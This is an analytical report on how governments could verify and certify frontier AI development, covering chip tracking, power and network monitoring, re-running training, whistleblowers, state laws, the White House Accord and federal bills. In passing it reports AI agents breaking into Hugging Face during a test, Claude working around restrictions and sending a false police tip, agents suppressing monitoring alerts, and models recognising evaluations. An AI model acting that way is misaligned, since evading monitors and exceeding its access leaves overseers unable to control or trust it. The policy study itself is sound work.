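In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the U.S. under secretary of state for arms control, accused China at a disarmament conference in Geneva of secretly testing a nuclear weapon in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* called this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. An international monitoring group said it had detected no such event, according to Ynet's *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026).

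Days later another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, released some of the evidence. A seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from China's main test site, about 450 miles away. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than an explosion, but that independent experts did not immediately agree.

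Both official statements could be honest. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban treaty's organisation, said the treaty provides mechanisms that could address smaller explosions, but nobody can use them until it enters into force, KION reported. That requires ratification by the United States and China, among others. An outsider therefore has to choose between trusting a government that may know more than it has published and trusting a technical body that cannot yet use all its tools.

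The State Department's April 2025 report did not mention the alleged Chinese nuclear test, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. Officials may have reached their conclusion later or kept it in a classified annex, so a country's absence from the public report does not show that it complied. The IAEA's Safeguards Statement is more useful because it accounts for every state under safeguards and shows where the agency reached no conclusion.

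The IAEA's main weakness is that it depends on consent. It cannot enforce its findings, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, and the Additional Protocol binds only states that accept it. Its agreements with the five nuclear powers cover only selected facilities, so its conclusions reveal almost nothing about their weapons programmes. An AI inspectorate would be severely weakened if the United States and China negotiated similar terms, since they have most of the leading developers. A national government can use satellites and spies without asking permission, and its findings may be the only ones available about a rival that refuses inspectors.

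Governments can also pass intelligence to inspectors, who try to check it on the ground. In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites in North Korea, after its own samples contradicted the country's declaration and American satellite images drew attention to the sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The inspectors had concluded that the declaration was probably false, but they could do nothing more without the support of powerful governments. The agency still depends on that support, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that it loses legitimacy whenever its results enter political processes dominated by the great powers.

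### Applying the IAEA's tools to AI

Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI equivalent of each, both for developing models and for the computing hardware behind them. She grouped the tools by the source of their information: the state, the agency's own inspections and fieldwork, or other sources. She then assessed how technically complex each equivalent would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would be willing and able to introduce it, and whether they could do so within a year. Her article discusses three tools at length, none of which is an inspection technique. Two rely on information from states and one on open sources.

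She rates an open-source database as highly feasible. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. A similar database for AI could gather model releases, patents and chip shipping records. Independent researchers could build one without permission from any government or developer.

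Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some states report to the IAEA more often than their agreements require, or give it extra information, for instance about exports of uranium ore concentrate. AI developers could similarly publish incident reports and the detailed results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Many already publish some safety information, but the scheme would work only as long as they were willing to continue.

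The equivalent of the IAEA's itemised material list would be a confidential inventory of the chips, servers, networking equipment and other hardware in a data centre. Krawec gives this a low rating because it would require a central body with the power to demand it. That seems too pessimistic for domestic certification, since a legislature could require inventories from companies in its own country without waiting for an international agency.

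These ratings measure how easily somebody could introduce a tool, not how much it would help an official decide whether to sign. The database is easy to build because developers need not cooperate, but a company hiding a training run would try to leave little for it to collect. An inventory is harder to obtain, but it gives inspectors a specific number of chips to count. Krawec therefore recommends using overlapping sources. For example, a shipping record in the database might show that a company had bought more chips than it listed in its inventory.

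None of this solves the problem of judging what a model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the people they inspect, whereas those verifying an AI capability need comparable ability themselves. That may be too strong, because a tester can sometimes recognise a successful attack without knowing how to carry it out. But the objection is stronger when a test finds nothing, because a less capable tester is more likely to have missed the ability.

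## What can be checked about AI development

Testing a finished model covers only part of what an official would have to certify. The official would also need to know whether the developer has other models, how it used its chips, and whether it has unreported chips. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to find out, but a government could use only some of them today.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back international work on technical and institutional tools that would let people "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible, although the Straits Times' *AI industry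 slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* described the statement as a call to help slow the release of advanced models.

The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They signed as employees, but CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks of advanced AI* quoted sympathetic replies posted by OpenAI and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign. He wants the government to hold the tools and make the decisions, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies want a neutral body to verify that everyone else is slowing down too, because none of them can credibly slow down alone. The Institute for Progress (IFP) later recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

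The same tools would supply the evidence for a certificate. An official might, for example, want to certify that a company has trained no model using more than 10²⁵ operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides this kind of problem into four claims, all of which must be true. The company must have described its declared training runs accurately, and those runs must obey the rules. It must have done no large undeclared work in its known data centres, and it must have no hidden data centre big enough to matter. A violator can choose to break whichever claim inspectors check least well, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching a breach of that claim.

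### Counting and locating chips

Inspectors could start counting chips almost at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a simple version in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show whether any are removed. They would need permission to enter but no new technology.

Chips could also report their own locations. A chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Light travels 3,000 km in ten milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 1,500 km from the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart think this method probably needs better security than chips have now.

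New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre.

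Chips already in use are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15 percent in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. If these are comparable to H100s, one percent of them could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days.

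A full count of an owner's chips would show how much computing power the owner has, which limits how much training it can do, but not whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a prohibited model.

### Power and network measurements

Instruments inside a data centre can help inspectors detect undeclared work. An inspector adds up the work the company has declared, estimates how much electricity and chip time it should have taken, and compares the estimate with readings from power meters. If the chips drew more power than the declared work needed, or the work took suspiciously long, the chips may also have been doing undeclared work.

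The answer is only as precise as the measurements. If a hypothetical company runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the inspector's estimate could be wrong by 5 percent, up to 360,000 chip-hours could go unexplained without looking unusual. At the H100 speeds used earlier, that is about 5 × 10²³ operations. An official certifying a limit of 10²⁵ operations could probably accept an error of this size. But it is half the 10²⁴ limit in the draft agreement on superintelligence, and about fifty times the level at which that agreement would require approval for a run.

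A network tap copies some of the data that passes between chips or servers, and inspectors can compare the copy with what the declared work should have produced. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange data freely within the group but have an outside connection that is fast enough to answer users and too slow to join a large training run efficiently. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology if inspectors have physical access.

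Most of the other instruments need more research. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, precise readings might require making and installing millions of sensors or taps, one for every AI chip. The strongest taps would also require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips.

Engineers have begun small trials of verification equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes a pilot that uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing is testing equipment on H100 servers while a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes the results, including unfavorable ones. A rack holds dozens of chips, while frontier developers were already using close to hundreds of thousands in early 2025.

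Chips could instead keep signed logs of their own work. This would give inspectors the clearest view, because they would not have to infer anything from outside. But the party under inspection owns the chips, and the chips' security features have a poor record. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in these features across its own and AMD's products. If the flaws were in the hardware, owners might have to replace the chips, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

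All these instruments work only at sites that inspectors know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, explicitly leaves undeclared computing to other methods.

### Re-running declared work

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. An inspector can check a company's description of a training run by repeating parts of the run.

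During training, the company saves the state of the model at intervals, along with the code and data used in between. It immediately gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each record, so any later change would be detectable. The inspector picks a few stretches of the run at random and repeats each one from its saved state, using the same code and data. If the records are accurate, the model should end up close to the next saved state. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes random sampling of this kind to keep costs down, with the analysis done on computers with no outside connection.

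A successful check is good evidence of how the company made the model and how many operations it took, but provides no evidence about runs the company did not declare. The company might also fabricate the record of a run, and researchers are still working on tests that would reliably expose this.

Secrecy may be a greater obstacle. To repeat a developer's work, the inspector's computers need its model, code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, but they call this "a tall order". Lawfare describes a cryptographic alternative, in which one side runs an agreed program on its private data. The other side sees only the result and proof that the agreed program ran on the right data.

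War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* is more doubtful about how well such methods can separate checking from spying. Each gain in assurance may expose something valuable, and better AI analysis helps inspectors both find violations and infer secrets from the same evidence. This should matter less when a government inspects its own companies. The companies would still worry about leaks to competitors, but the government could set confidentiality rules and punish inspectors who broke them.

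### Testing finished models

Before testing a model, an inspector has to confirm that it is the one the company actually uses. A hardware feature called Confidential Computing can help by letting two parties approve a program and run it together without seeing each other's data. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic. Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not be secure enough to rely on if a well-resourced state is trying to cheat.

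Even when the right model is tested, a pass is only weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

Scher suggests using tests of AI models to warn of possible violations. If an agreement has frozen computing power and research, models should stop improving, so an unexplained jump in ability would suggest that somebody had broken the rules. It would not be proof, because researchers cannot accurately predict how much a given amount of training will improve a model. Governments could use tests this way now if developers gave them access before release, but testers would never see a model that a company kept entirely secret.

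### Interviews and whistleblowers

Frontier models have so far needed large teams. Developers listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. If each of 500 people had an independent 0.5 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 92 percent, compared with about 22 percent for a team of 50. The 0.5 percent is invented, and real colleagues' decisions are not independent, because they may all believe in the project or all fear the same security service.

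Whistleblower programmes need little new technology, and the same work calls them "implementation-ready". Employees could confidentially review some of their employer's declarations, so that they would recognise a false statement. Regular meetings with inspectors would make it harder for a state to silence them. Financial rewards may also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and Scher notes it has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

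An employee may unintentionally reveal a violation in an interview, for instance by contradicting a colleague. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff. Researchers disagree about whether to add lie detectors to such interviews. Scher includes research on lie detectors among his options because even an unreliable signal could prompt a closer look. Because governments could abuse better lie detectors, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* does not recommend developing them.

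A company could also submit regular attestations signed by, say, five employees from different divisions. Scher considers this easy to do but ineffective against a highly competent violator.

The value of all this evidence depends on how many people a violation requires. If AI systems do most of the research, a few trusted employees may be able to carry one out, although somebody would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

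### Intelligence on undeclared sites

Whistleblowers may reveal a hidden data centre, but governments can also search for one using satellite images. These are fairly reliable for sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because such sites need large and distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size.

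Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough that investigators could plausibly check each one. For sites of around 0.1 megawatts, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary commercial buildings use about as much power as a site that size.

How well satellites can detect violations depends on the limit in the law. If the limit is 10²⁵ operations, a site with 10,000 H100s could exceed it in about a month, and satellites have a reasonable chance of finding a site that size. If the limit is 10²⁴, a site with 1,000 H100s could exceed it just as quickly, and satellites would probably miss it.

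These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might hide one with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be difficult. They also warn that the 10-megawatt figure is based on a single public study. Intelligence agencies may do better, especially when they combine images with intercepted communications and informants' reports.

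Governments can use these methods today. But Harack, Trager and colleagues think in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the methods mostly reveal a rival's broad activities, such as its investment in chips and power, and are of limited use for finding out what the chips are computing. Other governments may also be unable to check the evidence.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He and Thiergart had earlier recommended concentrating on tracking chips, because hidden buildings may be difficult to find and developers may learn to train one model across many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments could track every new chip to a monitored site, they would need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement began.

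### Why small-scale research is harder to check

A large training run leaves evidence because it needs thousands of chips and megawatts of power. Much of the research that improves AI needs neither. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or around 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025 and could do that much work in under four days. A training run of 10²⁵ operations is ten thousand times larger.

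Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size. Better power meters would not solve the problem, because eight chips do less than 0.1 percent of the work of a data centre with 10,000 chips. Inspectors who did find an experiment would still have to work out what it was for.

Some factors make prohibited research easier to detect or deter. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually have to test them at a scale that is easier to detect. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Most people also obey the law. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, although he calls this figure speculative.

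He also proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for new methods. This would make the results of secret research hard to use on the largest data centres, though it would not prevent the research itself. AI systems could do much of the reviewing and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would then have to be confident that the company had shown them all the code and that the reviewing system was reliable.

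Automated research could undo several of these advantages. Developers can easily copy an AI system that does research, and a small number of chips may be enough to run it. Secret research would depend much less on rare experts whom inspectors could watch or interview. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms for verifying research restrictions but is uncertain how well they would work.

### How soon the methods could be ready

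In the clearest overall estimate, Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. One version of their plan for doing this requires special verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked.

Funding suggests that effort has barely begun. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reported $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on secure devices attached to AI chips, one of the leading approaches, and projected another $2 million to $10 million for related work after announcements in 2025. These sums are very small compared with the cost of a frontier data centre.

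Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about an agreement needed at short notice. They agree that most methods require years of research but think physical inspections can often make up for missing technology. They also expect that engineers could design and test one version of the attached device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious about such devices. It lists unsolved technical and security problems and predicts that violators will be able to get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress.

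Much of the disagreement comes from what each group assumes governments would accept. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support for an agreement. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that inspections must not expose it. Under those assumptions, foreign inspectors would be unlikely to have free access to the data centres doing that work, so the missing technology becomes essential.

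The papers also differ on how small a site inspectors must cover. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. A government that accepted this narrower aim would have less to build, but its certificate could not cover smaller projects.

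The newest of these works, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), gives no dates. This Safe AI Forum paper by American, Chinese and other researchers divides the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity and calls for more testing and for research that both countries can trust. The four works are not four independent opinions, because Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage each helped write two of them.

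### What a clean report proves

A clean report is one in which inspectors found no violation. How much it should reassure an official depends on how likely the inspectors were to find a violation if there was one. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the detection rates of these methods for AI.

Imagine 1,000 companies, of which 100 are breaking the rules. Before any inspection, the chance that a randomly chosen company is a violator is 10 percent. Inspectors catch 60 of the 100 and never accuse an honest company. Clean reports then go to the 900 honest companies and the 40 violators that escaped, so the chance that a company with a clean report is a violator is 40 in 940, or about 4.3 percent. In general:

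chance of violation after a clean report = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Let p be the chance of violation before the inspection and d the chance that inspectors detect a violation. Suppose 100 of 1,000 developers are violators (p = 10 percent) and inspectors catch only 20 of them (d = 20 percent). Of the 980 developers not caught, 80 are violators, or about 8.2 percent. The official has learned very little, since the chance of violation was already only 10 percent before the inspection.

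Several checks can catch many more violators than one, but only if they fail for different reasons. Four independent checks, each with a 60 percent chance of detecting a violator, would all miss it only about 2.6 percent of the time. If all four miss the same 40 percent of violators, the combined detection rate stays at 60 percent.

| Evidence | Chance of violation |
|---|---|
| No inspection | 10% |
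| One clean report, 20% detection | 8.2% |
| One clean report, 60% detection | 4.3% |
| Four independent clean reports, 60% detection each | 0.3% |
| Four clean reports, 60% detection each, with the same blind spot | 4.3% |
| Four clean reports, 60% detection each, with a smaller shared blind spot | 2.2% |

The last row is probably closer to real inspections. It assumes that 20 of the 100 violators work at sites no inspector knows about, and that each check independently catches three quarters of the other 80. Four checks catch nearly all of those 80 but none of the 20, so even a hundred checks of the same kind would leave the chance at about 2.2 percent.

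Chip counts at declared sites, power meters, network taps and re-runs can all miss the same hidden site. An official who already has clean reports from them would probably gain more from a whistleblower programme or better intelligence than from another check of this kind. Repeating the checks every quarter has the same weakness, since checks that missed a hidden site in March will usually miss it again in June.

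The official's starting estimate of the chance of a violation matters too, and inspectors cannot measure it directly. If that estimate was 50 percent, a clean report from an inspection with a 60 percent chance of detecting a violation would lower it to about 29 percent. A government that distrusts a rival can therefore accept that the inspectors did their job well and still refuse to certify.

False alarms mainly make bad reports less reliable. If inspectors also wrongly accused 5 percent of the 900 honest companies, a company with a clean report would have about a 4.5 percent chance of being in violation, almost the same as without false alarms. But 45 of the 105 accused companies would be innocent, so a law that imposed sanctions after a single bad report would often punish companies that had done nothing wrong.

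The arithmetic does not determine how low the chance must be before an official signs. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, neither number came from a technical expert, and each reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept. The negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify without inspections.

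## What AI developers attest to their governments

Governments use few technical checks on AI training today, so an official who had to certify an American developer would rely mostly on what the company had told the authorities. California already requires some of these statements, New York and Illinois will require more from January 2027, and six companies have made promises to the White House. These statements and promises concern safety plans, incidents and internal controls, and none of them requires a company to state that it is not building a prohibited capability.

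### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. They must review the framework every year and publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new frontier model.

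Large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule. The public doesn't see these summaries, but they are probably the most useful part of the reporting for a certifying official. Companies often use a model internally well before they release it, so the summaries could alert the state to abilities that nobody outside the company has tested. However, the company both writes the summary and chooses how to do the assessment.

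SB 53 does not ban any capability, so a company could report that its latest model can help a novice make a nerve agent, describe its safeguards, and comply fully. The law's compute threshold also excludes smaller projects. Alder, the invented company whose programming model could be used to attack power grids, used 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations and would not have to give California a statement.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody is hurt. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a security exercise when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026,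 so the company could have argued that it had nothing to report, but it announced the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a similar gap in a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns but covers only incidents outside structured testing.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold as California's SB 53. Developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. New York has already opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to its main duties.

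A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin only in 2028, so an official relying on the three laws in 2027 would still be reading mostly unaudited statements.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring developers to state whether they are within a limit. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations in training. A developer that sends no notification implies that its models are below the threshold, but it signs nothing to that effect. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying misleading information, which is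 a much more serious threat than the American fines.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, defends the decision to begin with companies' own accounts, because developers have much of the expertise and AI changes so fast that detailed rules written now could lock in bad policy. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies the power to verify what they are told. California currently has little capacity to do this checking. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a first step and want the state to build up its capacity for independent testing and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

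Two recently signed California laws create a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom's recommendations of 18 November, which are not law, would go further, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training as well as before release, and the state could limit recursive self-improvement. It would do so by capping the computing power a company can devote to having AI systems do AI research, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. A company could attest to staying below such a cap, and auditors could check its statement against records from its data centres. The auditors would first need a rule for deciding when a programming assistant is doing research.

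### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor would also check it, and a committee of independent directors would receive all the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

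One clause, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), resembles a ban. In it, each company promises that its models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". But a company could keep this promise and still build a model that is very good at hacking, as long as the model hacked only what it was supposed to. Even this promise may be hard to keep, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models reached outside systems during testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

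The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House announced some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no date by which they must finish, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor had examined any of its models.

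The accord also has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. If one company's auditor spends a year trying to defeat its controls and another's spends a week reading company policies, both can report that the controls work. Each report goes to the company's own board committee, and the accord does not require anyone to send it to the government. An official preparing a certificate might therefore have to ask companies to share their reports voluntarily.

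Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Super Intelligence Force, which agreed on the deadlines with the companies, may recommend firmer requirements. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that its charter proposes studying whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

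### Who would check the company

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, but its members have several proposals, and they disagree about who should do the checking.

| Proposal | Who would check the company | Power over a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Government could block a dangerous model | Original introduced in July; revised outline in November |
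| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Advanced models would need approval before release | Announced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Government could block release and require limits on capability growth | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A judge could halt a model at the department's request | Circulating among lawmakers |
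| S. 5601 | The Pentagon, from contractors' reports | None | In committee |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system.

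Under the July version of FRONTIER, a new under secretary of commerce would license the verification organisations, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this approach, argues that competing organisations will improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law. The government could revoke an organisation's licence if its work fails in practice. This is a sensible incentive, but it works only after somebody discovers the failure, so a verifier that misses a hidden model could keep its licence for years.

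Competition also gives a verifier a reason to please its clients. Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That condition removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the evaluator would still want to be hired again. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron accounts that concealed enormous debts, even though its fees did not depend on a clean audit. It earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning evaluators to companies and paying them from a common fund.

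The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, would avoid the client relationship by putting government staff inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because a company can use a model extensively, and cause great harm with it, without ever selling it. Requiring approval only at release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The Act's evaluators might not have prevented it either, since the agents escaped during a test.

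SAFE also comes closest to letting an official certify something about capabilities. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, could require companies to specify and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. An official could then certify that a company had stayed within its limits, though with more confidence for limits on inputs such as chips than for limits on capability growth. Most of the measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

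S. 5601 has a narrower subject, but its timetable is the closest to a regular certification. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on 29 September. It would cover companies that have Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that these contractors would describe how they vet staff, control access and protect models from theft, and would disclose known or suspected security incidents. They would submit this with every bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to report an acute national security risk, and the secretary of defense would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees.

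A contractor's recertification would still be an attestation, because no official would have to sign a finding that it was true. It would cover the risk of model theft but not what the model can do. The requirement also depends on the company wanting Pentagon business. The department left Anthropic out of its May agreements with eight AI companies, and a developer that had no qualifying contracts and wanted none would not have to certify anything.

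Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require broader statements, with executives signing safety and compliance certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury. The act is only a framework so far, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that it does not define "AI company".

### What the signer knows

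An executive can sign a false statement believing it is true, and recent incidents suggest that this would happen fairly often. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

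In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If an Anthropic executive had signed a statement in August that no model had interfered with a public website, the statement would have been false without the executive knowing it.

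Short reporting deadlines do little about late discovery, because the clock starts when the company discovers the incident. If discovery takes two months, a 15-day deadline produces a report after about 75 days and a 72-hour deadline after about 63. Better monitoring would shorten the delay far more than a stricter deadline. To its credit, Anthropic looked for these incidents and published what it found, though a company that looked less carefully would have been able to attest to a cleaner record.

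Monitoring may also get harder. According to California's complaint in its lawsuit against OpenAI, the company reported in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If so, an executive's knowledge of these systems depends partly on the systems not interfering with the monitoring, a problem that a factory manager attesting to emissions does not have.

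Executives asked to attest under these conditions would probably insist on adding "to the best of my knowledge", which changes the claim from one about the company to one about the signer's beliefs. If Alder had attested in March that it possessed no forbidden system, the phrase would have made a false statement true. By the end of June the company knew it had such a system, so the statement would have been false even with the phrase.

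Punishing someone for failing to know what nobody knew would be unfair, and few sensible people would sign without some such protection. But the clause also rewards a chief executive whose staff don't pass on bad news. US securities law deals with this by making the signer responsible for finding out. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the heads of public companies to certify that, based on their knowledge, a financial report contains no material untruth, and that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention.

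In an attestation, an AI company's executive could state that, to the best of their knowledge, no model has a prohibited capability, and state without qualification that the company has tested every model above a certain size by a listed method. If the company had skipped one of those models, the second statement would be false, whatever the executive believed about the models' capabilities. An inspector could check that statement against the test records.

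Prosecutors can still find it hard to prove what an executive knew. They charged Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, with false certification among other crimes. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty in the accounting fraud and testified against him. He said they had hidden the fraud from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count.

### Liability for false statements

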